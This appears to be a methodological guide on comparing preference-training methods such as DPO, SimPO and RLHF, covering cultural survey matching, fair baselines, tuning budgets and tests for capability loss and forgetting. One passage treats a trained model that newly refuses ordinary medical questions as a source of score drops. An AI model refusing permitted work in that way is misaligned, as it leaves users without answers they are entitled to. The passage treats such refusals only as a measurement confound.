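| Target | A population as a whole | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint coverage | 4 | 0 | 0 |
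| Steerability | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distribution matching | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The two zeros in the top row matter most for cultural claims. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested whether a model's answers cover the views held in different countries, so a paper that claims this will have to build its own test. The counts come from one search with strict entry rules, so they don't prove that nobody has tried. The zero for steerability partly reflects how the survey sorted papers, and default behaviour has no row.

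Wu and Bodhwani want every result to come with its target, its population, the way researchers collected the human and model answers, and the measure. For a claim about survey answers, that gives a sentence with blanks like the one for capabilities:

> Starting from [checkpoint], the method brings the model's [default or steered] answers closer to those of [population, survey and year] than [baseline] does, by at least [d] on [distance measure]. The distance is measured over [questions], with model answers obtained by [sampling or option probabilities].

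For viewpoint coverage, the distance gives way to coverage and validity, and the survey to the people who supplied the views.

### Does alignment training narrow a model's answers?

Papers that offer an alternative to RLHF often assume that standard alignment makes a model's answers too uniform. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs, whereas preference training can turn a 70/30 split among labelers into odds of about 4,800 to 1 in the model's answers, as in the earlier example.

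Sorensen and colleagues measured how closely pretrained models and their aligned versions matched human answers to a personality questionnaire and to survey questions put to people in Japan, the United States and Germany. The aligned version was further from the human answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons they list. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the team could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were the same model before and after alignment.

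Less variety in a model's answers is not always bad. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. Ten answers from the pretrained model formed 9.3 distinct clusters on average, compared with 3.6 for the version trained as an assistant. On these questions, the drop may simply mean fewer wrong answers.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing is the fault of RLHF. Ziaei followed one family of models, from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to the Tulu 3 assistants, and had each model answer six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries. The measure was the spread (standard deviation) of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 is ideal:

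- The pretrained model scored 1.22, which is too varied.
- After training on demonstrations, the score was 0.59.
- After DPO it was 0.64, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning 0.60.

Nearly all the narrowing happened before preference training began. The pretrained model's spread was about equally wide for the five Western countries and the other seven, but after training on demonstrations the two groups differed, with scores of 0.81 and 0.43 respectively. Some of the drop may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model received plain text and the other models received a chat format.

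Models lose output variety at different stages of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety during training on demonstrations and the other during DPO. If the loss comes from the demonstrations, replacing RLHF with another preference method will not prevent it. A study therefore needs scores from the pretrained model, the checkpoint just before preference training, and the finished models.

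Removing safety alignment can raise or lower the variance of a model's survey answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested versions of two open models without their safety alignment. The ratio of the variance in the model's answers to the variance in people's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

Further training can also reverse the narrowing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the 60/40 population, this chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For the model that always picks A, it is 1, or 1.9 times as high. Three of the four small models they tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's survey answers, the ratios for all four were close to 1.

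Ziaei's fine-tuning on survey data had the opposite effect, cutting the spread of the Tulu DPO model from 0.64 to 0.50, and raising the temperature did not restore it. The most likely reason is that Ziaei used DPO, which pushes a model towards one answer of each pair, whereas Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to imitate many people's answers, which teaches how common each answer is.

A model's answers can be as varied as a population's without matching their distribution. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model picks A 40% of the time while the population picks it 60% of the time. Two randomly drawn answers are as likely to agree for the model as for the population, even though most of the model's answers are B and most of the population's are A.

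## Build a fair baseline: same data, same compute, equal tuning

Both kinds of claim compare a method with a baseline, and a poorly tuned baseline can make almost any new method look good. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that careful tuning mattered a great deal for every method they tried, and warned that other papers might have reported poor baseline results because they tuned too little.

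A matched comparison gives each method the same starting model, data, compute and tuning effort. It also needs the same rule for choosing checkpoints and the same test conditions.

### Starting model

Which method performs best can depend on the model that training starts from. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) applied DPO and seven related methods to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from different amounts of demonstration data. SimPO and ORPO outperformed ASFT when the starting model had learned from all the demonstrations, but ASFT outperformed both when the starting model had learned from 3% of them.

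Some methods are designed to start from a different checkpoint. ORPO, for example, is meant to replace the demonstration stage, so it normally starts from the pretrained model. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO from two starting points on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. (All AlpacaEval 2 scores here include its correction for answer length.) ORPO scored 14.8% from the pretrained model. It scored 24.1% from a checkpoint already trained on demonstrations, with the imitation part of its loss removed, while DPO scored 23.4% from the same checkpoint. A paper that ran ORPO only as designed would have shown DPO ahead by almost 9 points. It is safer to run such a method both as designed and from the shared checkpoint.

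### Data, including when methods need different kinds

All methods should see the same prompts and, where possible, the same preference pairs. When they need different kinds of data, a researcher can usually derive them from one source:

- KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. Splitting each pair gives it one of each.
- Imitation training can use the preferred answer of each pair.
- Reinforcement learning writes its own answers, so it can share only the prompts and the source of the judgments. If a strong model scores those answers, the same model should label DPO's pairs.

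The source of the labels matters because gains from a better labeller can be mistaken for gains from a better method. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to rank their answers, their results improved significantly even though the algorithm stayed the same.

Fixed preference pairs can also put DPO at a disadvantage that has little to do with its loss function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, describes a theoretical result that methods learning from a fixed dataset need it to cover any answer the model might give, while methods that sample new answers need coverage only of the answers the best model would give. When the dataset is narrow, a fair comparison with reinforcement learning should therefore include iterative DPO, which collects new answers during training.

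Sometimes a method's main contribution is new data, such as labels based on written principles or collected from five countries. The comparison then needs four runs, with each algorithm, old and new, trained on both the old and the new labels. Suppose DPO scores 60 with the old labels and 63 with the new ones, while the new algorithm scores 60.5 and 63.5. The new labels add 3 points and the new algorithm adds half a point. A paper that reported only the 60 and the 63.5 could credit the algorithm with the entire 3.5-point gain. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses half of this design, comparing preference datasets while keeping DPO fixed.

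### Compute

A method's compute should include everything used to get from the starting model to the finished one. For DPO, that is mostly the training run. For reinforcement learning, it also includes generating answers during training, scoring them, and training any reward model. The cost of paid labels should be counted too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, at about $10,000 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

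Training methods can use very different amounts of compute. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on school mathematics with a reinforcement learning method called SGRPO and 49.1% with DPO. But SGRPO used 2.8 GPU-hours (hours on one high-end processor), while DPO used 0.33. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO scored slightly lower than DPO despite using 6.1 GPU-hours compared with 0.07.

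An equal-compute test would use the extra hours to train DPO on more pairs, make more passes through the data or do more tuning. If DPO stops improving before all the hours are used, that is worth reporting, because it means reinforcement learning can benefit from compute that DPO can't.

### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

On a summarization task, Gorbatovski and colleagues raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points just by adding and tuning a β setting, which the original method lacks. Without it, ASFT would have looked barely better than its starting model. After they tuned all eight methods, the win rates ranged from 87.2% to 92.6%.

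Giving one method more tuning attempts raises its best score on average, even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose all settings are equally good and the scores vary by chance in a bell curve with standard deviation s. On average, the best of 12 scores is 1.63s above the mean, and the best of 48 is 2.23s above it. The method with 48 attempts therefore gains 0.6s over the method with 12 just from having more attempts. If s is 1 point, that is half of the 1.2-point lead in the invented table.

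Those numbers come from Meng and colleagues, who listed 12 combinations of learning rate and β for DPO and 48 for SimPO, which has an extra setting. Even so, they took far more care with their DPO baseline than most researchers do. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes papers that search for the best version of a new method and compare it with a baseline at fixed default settings.

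Identical settings don't guarantee a fair baseline either. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces HyPO, a DPO variant, and compares it with DPO at the same learning rate and β, calling this a fair, one-to-one comparison. This isolates the effect of changing the loss at those settings, which came from a DPO recipe, but it can't show which method is better when each uses its own best settings.

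Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO over a dense grid of settings at several model sizes and concluded that tuning has to be repeated for each model, dataset and test. The settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs were only weakly related to the settings that did best on benchmarks. This makes the usual shortcut of choosing settings by that loss unreliable. Scores from checkpoints partway through a run were more useful, because they help to show early which settings are promising.

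Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, or the same GPU-hours for tuning, over hyperparameter ranges wide enough that the best value doesn't fall at the edge. The final checkpoint should be chosen by the same rule for every method. The winning run must be picked using different questions from those behind the paper's reported scores. Otherwise, the reported score for the best of 48 runs will be inflated by luck.

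### Prompts, decoding and marking

The test conditions include the prompt wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the temperature, the answer length limit and the marking rule. In Li's results, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on the mathematics test when answers had to be in a set format, and 62.9% when the marking software could look for the number elsewhere in the answer. A method could therefore gain about 50 points under the stricter rule by teaching the model only the format.

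### Fifty-one algorithms in one codebase

Li's March 2026 study puts 51 algorithms into one codebase to remove the differences between research groups' software. In that codebase, two methods that use the same data differ only in how they compute the loss. Li did about 240 training runs with Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some runs compared eight algorithms across model sizes. Another 100 compared 20 versions of DPO, including standard DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each.

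Training and the main test both used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The preference pairs came from models' own attempts at the training problems. Imitation training used the dataset's correct solutions instead, so it differs from DPO in data as well as method.

None of the 19 variants did significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, and only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a little evidence from a very different task, writing product reviews, where four alternatives, including ORPO, did not consistently beat DPO.

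Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point, but the evidence isn't precise enough to support that. ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the significance test, so a real gain of several points could fail it too. A software fault also made many runs ignore their seed, and 12 of the 20 variants finished with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Identical runs should have identical accuracies, yet the results show a spread in accuracy for every variant.

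The other headline result is that SimPO went from worst to best as the model grew:

| Training | 1.5B, strict marking | 7B, strict marking | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2 | 75.8 | not given |
| Imitation | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The ranking changes in the last column, which uses lenient marking. There, DPO is first of the five trained 7B models and SimPO is fourth. Lenient marking can pick the wrong number out of an answer, so neither column is fully reliable, but SimPO's rise seems to come mostly from formatting, which Li also names as the main cause.

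The 7B ranking is also uncertain because each score effectively comes from a single run. Li fixed the seed fault and repeated the runs at 1.5B and 3B, but the 7B "repeats" were identical. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B, which is smaller than the 4.0-point difference between two properly seeded DPO runs at 3B.

The training method also differed. The 7B models used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, while the 1.5B models had all their parameters trained. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways and found little difference. This is some evidence that LoRA wasn't the cause, but the 3B scores mostly reflect formatting failures, and the available hardware couldn't handle full training of a 7B model.

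Then there are the settings. Every method used the same learning rate, and Li did not tune the 20 variants individually, on the grounds that most practitioners would use published defaults. But the settings listed for SimPO are β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. To see why this matters, take SimPO's loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ (1/|w|) · log π(w) − (1/|l|) · log π(l) ] − γ )

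Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens, the word fragments that models process. There is no reference model π₀. The term in square brackets is the gap between the two answers' average log probabilities per token. This gap meets the target margin only when it exceeds γ/β.

- With Li's settings, γ/β is 5. The preferred answer has to be e⁵, or about 150, times as probable per token as the rejected one.
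- With the settings Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B Instruct (β = 2.5, γ = 1.4), γ/β is 0.56, and a ratio of 1.75 is enough.

Almost no pair of sensible answers will reach a ratio of 150, so training keeps pushing nearly every pair apart until the run ends. This may well be why SimPO did so badly at 1.5B, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same settings gave the highest strict score at 7B.

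Outside mathematics, the choice of method made little difference. On three general reasoning tests, the average score of every trained 1.5B model stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The methods could still cause capability loss under heavier training. According to the listed settings, each run made only about 150 small updates, and training this light causes little loss whatever the method. The study also used only one family of models, all from 2024 and none larger than 7 billion parameters.

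### Is SimPO better than DPO?

Many people think SimPO outperforms DPO. Meng and colleagues compared the two from four starting models, and SimPO won every time on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts with a model judge. They suggest this may be because a model writes by following its token probabilities, but DPO rewards it for *changes* in probability relative to the reference model. After DPO training, the preferred answer was the more probable one per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains this per-token probability directly. It also ran about 20% faster than a standard version of DPO. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi treat SimPO's advantage as settled and ask why it exists.

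The comparisons by other groups are less one-sided:

| Study | Starting model | Settings tried | SimPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 12 for DPO, 48 for SimPO | 3.8 to 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | same learning rates and epochs; 5 values of β for DPO, 24 pairs of β and γ for SimPO | at their best, SimPO wins 51% of comparisons and DPO 48% |
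| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 32 for SimPO; DPO tuned after an earlier recipe | 1.0 point lower on average over 11 tests |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | at least 24 for each | 2.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, with overlapping error ranges |
| Li | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 1 for each | 10.4 points lower at 1.5B, 2.0 higher at 7B |

Extra attempts are unlikely to explain the lead that Meng and colleagues found. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, 48 attempts instead of 12 would produce a 4-point lead only if the standard deviation of the scores were more than 6 points.

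The result from Geng and colleagues contradicts Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues measured SimPO at 28.4 on that test, against 36.1 for DPO. This 7.7-point gap makes up most of the 11.0 points by which SimPO trails DPO when scores are added up over all 11 tests. One possible reason is the choice of data. Geng and colleagues made three preference datasets, trained with DPO on each, and then tried SimPO on the one that had worked best with DPO.

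Ahrabian and colleagues also asked how well a method will do for someone who can't test many settings. At each method's 75th percentile (a setting better than three quarters of those tried), DPO won only 44% of its comparisons with SimPO. This favours SimPO, but the result depends on the grid, which included many DPO settings that taught the model almost nothing. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also tries to explain why SimPO's β and γ are difficult to set, so not everyone considers SimPO easy to tune.

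Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between pairwise and pointwise methods. Pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) use a loss that depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Pointwise methods (ASFT and three others) raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one separately. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3. The pairwise methods also scored higher with Mistral 7B, but not clearly so with a 3B model. Which pairwise method scored highest depended on the test and the model.

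These scores don't settle which method loses less capability, because most of them measure how much a judge likes the answers. Meng and colleagues also ran ability tests. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 40.5 before preference training, 40.3 after DPO and 35.3 after SimPO, although SimPO had the better chat scores. Starting from another Mistral checkpoint, both methods lowered the score by about 6 points. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the drops and suggest the training data, the settings or the chat format as possible causes.

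Published rankings of these methods are therefore poor evidence about a new model and dataset, so anyone who claims that a method beats DPO there has to run DPO on that model and dataset too.

### Starting models that score too low

Poor measurement can also make a baseline too weak. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the papers' scores for their starting models with scores for the same models from the developers' releases or standardized evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting model's reported score was far too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model.

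The likely causes of a low baseline score are mundane: the wrong answer format, scoring software that fails to find the answer, an unsuitable temperature, a length limit that is too short, or no worked examples in the prompt. Training can teach a model to cope with all of these, and the higher score then looks like better reasoning.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 500-question mathematics test even when the rewards were meaningless. The gain was 28.8 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random ones and 16.4 with rewards for format alone. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues used 64.3%, from a standardized evaluation, and at least two other papers also got about 64%. If the higher figure is right and the scores after training are unchanged, the gains shrink to about 14, 6 and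 1 points.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the trained models' scores would stay the same under better test conditions. Chandak and colleagues did not retest those models, which had not been released as far as they knew. Better conditions might raise the trained models' scores too, and if both sets of scores rose by the same amount, the original gains would remain. The re-examination therefore shows that the papers hadn't established their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score so that others can check the results.

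Li's study has the same problem. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports a GSM8K score of 91.6% for the 7B Instruct model. Li measured 75.8% for that model before training and 85.8% after the most successful training, which is still about 6 points below the published score for the starting model. At 1.5B, even the *pretrained* model scores 68.5% in Qwen's report, well above Li's best result of 58.0%. The two studies used different prompts and marking. Li gave all the methods the same test, so comparing them is still informative, but the comparison may largely reflect how well each method teaches a model to lay out its answers.

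### The minimum set of baselines

A claim that a method reduces capability loss or cultural bias needs at least four baselines:

1. **The untouched starting model**, under the same test conditions as everything else. If its score is well below the developer's published figure, the researchers should find out why before they train anything.
2. **The starting model with a good prompt.** For ability tests this means worked examples and a clear answer format. For cultural tests it might mean naming the user's country, or asking for several viewpoints. If a sentence in the prompt does as much as the new training, few people will need the training.
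3. **Plain DPO or RLHF, tuned as hard as the new method.** A claim to beat RLHF needs an actual RLHF run, and preferably one that mixes in pretraining data, since that version loses less capability.
4. **A random-data control.** For a method that selects data, this is a random selection of the same size, which accounted for much of BALIGN's apparent benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this comparison for a version of DPO that collects answers during training, over several seeds. For a method that supplies new labels or rewards, the control is the same training with the labels shuffled or the rewards drawn at random.

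Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1. These two controls rule out the possibility that DPO training adds headings regardless of the preference data.

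Equal tuning is affordable for small models. Li's DPO run at 7B took about 6 GPU-hours, so a search over 24 settings would take about 144, or roughly $430 at Li's assumed rate of $3 an hour. Wide searches on larger models can take far more compute. Ahrabian and colleagues spent about 86,000 GPU-hours on three methods. A team that can't afford equally wide searches can still give both methods the same small number of runs and publish every score instead of only the best.

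## Choose capability tests broad enough to find a loss

Even a perfectly matched comparison can find losses only in the abilities tested. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a version of DPO on preference pairs about company filings. Yuan then tested it on three tasks from the same field, repeating the training with eight seeds. On average, scores fell by 0.55 points for extracting three facts from a passage, 3.52 for writing a tool call (a structured request to another program), and 30.16 for sorting queries into five categories. Someone who tested only extraction could have concluded that the training caused no capability loss.

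It would have been hard to guess which task would suffer. The preference data contained tool calls but no examples of extraction or sorting, yet the model could still do extraction and became much worse at sorting. Yuan suggests that sorting did worst because its one-label answers are least like the long prose favored in most of the preference pairs, but three tasks and one model are too few to establish that.

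### What to include

A reasonable suite covers at least these abilities:

| Ability | Possible test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, scored by subject | gains in mathematics that hide losses in history or culture |
| Reasoning | GSM8K for small models, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) for stronger ones | scores near 100% or near guessing |
| Code | HumanEval | only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points |
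| Instruction following | IFEval | improvement here alongside losses elsewhere |
| Reading and long texts | DROP for passages, plus questions about documents as long as users will supply | good scores on passages that don't carry over to long documents |
| Factual calibration | stated confidence compared with accuracy | rising confidence with no rise in accuracy |
| Variety of answers | ten sampled answers per question | the same wrong answer ten times |

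Published suites often stop after the first four rows. For instance, Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in language models with HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. Their suite is broader than most, but it would miss a loss in handling long documents. An English-only suite will also miss losses in other languages, which need their own tests.

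Some tests should be very different from the alignment data. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.1 8B learned a number puzzle called Countdown by imitating another model's solutions, and its win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzle, the win rate was 42.0%. The paper also tested resistance to harmful requests, because fine-tuning often weakens it.

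Stable scores on tests far from the training task don't prove that a method avoids capability loss. In Li's study, scores on three general reasoning tests barely changed, but the training runs were very light, so heavier training might still cause a loss.

### Leave room for the score to fall

When a model scores close to 100%, most of the questions are much easier than they need to be, and the model can get noticeably worse while still answering them. A simple formula from educational testing shows the size of the effect:

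P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. Take a model that scores 98% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, and lower its ability by one unit. The easy score falls to about 95% and the hard one to about 27%. The same loss costs 3 points on one test and 23 on the other, and 3 points can easily disappear in the noise.

A high starting score hides the moderate losses that most comparisons are about, though not a collapse. Yuan's sorting task started at 93.75% and still fell 30 points. In Yuan's tool-call task, which started at 98.75%, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, but the probability per token of the correct answer fell by about 65% in one measurement and 20% in another (the two measurements used different numerical precision and starting checkpoints). Recording this probability can therefore reveal a loss before many answers change.

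Scores near guessing have the opposite problem. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions a model truly knows, on a test with k options and accuracy a, as

known = (k·a − 1) / (k − 1)

With four options and 30% accuracy, this is under 7%, so there is almost nothing to lose.

How much room a test leaves for scores to change depends on the model. Leading models score near the ceiling on MMLU, and leaked questions can also push scores towards it. For the much smaller models in most methods papers, it makes sense to begin with tests on which the model scores well above chance and well below 90% before alignment.

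### Look behind the average

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in one score for a whole suite. That is convenient, but here is what it can do with ten invented tests:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, each | 67 | 69 | +2 |
| Questions about long documents | 67 | 47 | −20 |
| Average of all ten | 67.0 | 66.8 | −0.2 |

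The average says that almost nothing happened. Anyone who uses the model to read contracts would disagree. Every test needs its own row.

An average over runs can hide a loss too. Suppose training lowers the code score by 10 points in one run and the mathematics score by 10 points in another. The average drop for each ability is then only 5 points, although each run had a 10-point drop in one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the worst ability within each run, averaged over runs, as well as the average for each ability.

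The same thing happens inside a single test. Harmon and colleagues counted the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and the other way round. If 100 of 1,000 questions go each way, accuracy doesn't change. But if the model originally got 500 right, it has lost a fifth of its correct answers, and the new ones don't help a user who needed those it lost.

Some of these changes are due to chance. On a four-option test, a model that guesses will be right once for every three times it is wrong, so a score of 70% includes about 10 points of lucky guesses. If the score is also 70% after training, Harmon and colleagues' correction estimates that 3% of all questions (0.10 × 0.30) change from right to wrong by chance. This assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options, which real models may not do. A more direct control is to test the starting model twice and count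 how many answers change without training. Answers can also change from right to wrong during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, up to 25% of a benchmark's questions were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end.

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training, on 12 benchmarks. Instruction training caused low to moderate forgetting overall, highest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved greatly. Reasoning training that started from pretrained models produced a similar pattern. These results are a good reason to report cultural knowledge separately, even when no claim about culture is being tested. Most of the models were public releases with different training data, so the study can't show which training method causes the most forgetting.

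### Losses that accuracy tests miss

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and always states 65% confidence. Its error is 0.05. If training leaves accuracy at 60% but raises the stated confidence to 90%, the error becomes 0.30, and an accuracy test shows no change.

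Most tests score one answer per question, so they can miss a loss of variety. In the Qwen3-14B comparison in *The Alignment Tax*, the pretrained model's ten answers to a question all fell into one group of similar wording for 1.0% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the version trained as an assistant.

That also matters outside creative writing. A common way to catch doubtful answers is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When all ten answers agree, this check is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities still helped a little on such questions, showing more uncertainty for a wrong answer than for a right one 60% of the time.

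The headline figure makes the effect's size look much more certain than it is. The effect was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. The study's standard limit of 40 tokens per answer also makes answers look alike. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the figure for Qwen from 32% to 8%, although the paper also reports 33.5% on 200 questions with the 200-token limit. The result also depends on the grouping rule. On the full set of 790 questions, 40% had a single group of answers when the study compared wording and 79% when it compared numerical representations of meaning.

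The paper attributes the loss of variety more to DPO than to training on demonstrations, but its evidence is fairly thin. In one line of models, the share of single-group questions rose from 1.5% (3 questions) after demonstrations to 4.0% (8 questions) after DPO. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after demonstrations and then to 8.01 after DPO. In a second line, the Tülu 3 models, the average rose slightly after preference training and reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have to measure variety in their own model, using the same answer length, temperature and grouping rule before and after training.

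### Find out whether the ability is gone

A lower score shows that the model did worse under the test's conditions. The drop could have several causes, and each requires a different check.

A lower score can come from a change in answer format, so this is the first explanation to rule out. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% under a rule that accepted "1" for "Item 1". Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter, or buried the answer in a Python program. To check for such changes, evaluators can mark every answer as exactly right, right in another form, wrong, or unreadable, using rules fixed before the final runs. These marks also show when format is not the explanation. At the end of Yuan's training, 10.6% of the answers in the sorting task had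 no valid label, while 25.8% had a valid but wrong one. A changed format is still a problem if the user's software depends on the old one, but it is easier to fix than a lost capability.

Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly before training. Afterwards it gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and refuses 25. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 60/75, or 80%, so the 20-point fall may be entirely due to refusals. But the refused questions could have been the hardest, in which case the 80% would overstate the trained model's ability. A fair comparison uses both models' accuracy on the 75 questions that both answered. Rewording the refused questions so that they sound harmless then shows whether the trained model can still answer them correctly.

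An ability that seems lost may also return with a different prompt. Some of the code models in Harmon and colleagues' study kept writing code after giving an answer, and adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. Researchers should try the same small set of prompts on the starting model and the trained one, and pick the best prompt for each using questions that don't count towards the reported score.

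If no prompt works, brief retraining can show whether the model still has the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the knowledge was lost, they retrained the model on one pass through half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored about 96%, even when the retraining came after all the training on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

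Retraining on half of the original questions is a lot. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) says that retraining usually requires 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them. The check works best for facts, because the model can't work out a fictional person's birthday from someone else's. Retraining might teach a skill such as arithmetic again, so it helps to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and compare the two.

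Even then, a low score may not mean the model lacks the ability, since it could be capable of the task and still do it badly in the test setting. One way to check for this is to give the model the same task with a different stated purpose.

### Why training causes forgetting

Capability loss can occur partly because new data crowds out old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture that shows its old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour otherwise. If the model learns only by imitating examples of the new behaviour, the best fit has β = 0, because giving any probability to the old behaviour makes those examples less likely. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, the best fit has β = λ. This is a toy model, but it helps explain why mixing pretraining data into RLHF reduced the losses in InstructGPT.

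Training a model to imitate examples can damage its capabilities even when every example is correct. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), Liang, Jin and colleagues consider a simple classifier that can express the same answer in several ways, such as "4" and "four". Each expression's score is an average for the answer plus a bonus for style, and the highest score wins. Suppose the right answer is "no", with an average of 1.0 against 0.5 for "yes". If imitation has given one way of saying "yes" a bonus of 0.8, and no way of saying "no" more than 0.1, "yes" wins with 1.3 against at most 1.1. They prove that imitation can cause such errors on a task the model learned earlier, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness causes none. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including a model that starts with no style preferences and exactly calculated reinforcement learning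 updates.

*Retaining by Doing* compared imitation with reinforcement learning in real language models. It trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in performance on the others. Imitation used correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own correct answers.

| Model and training task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
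|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
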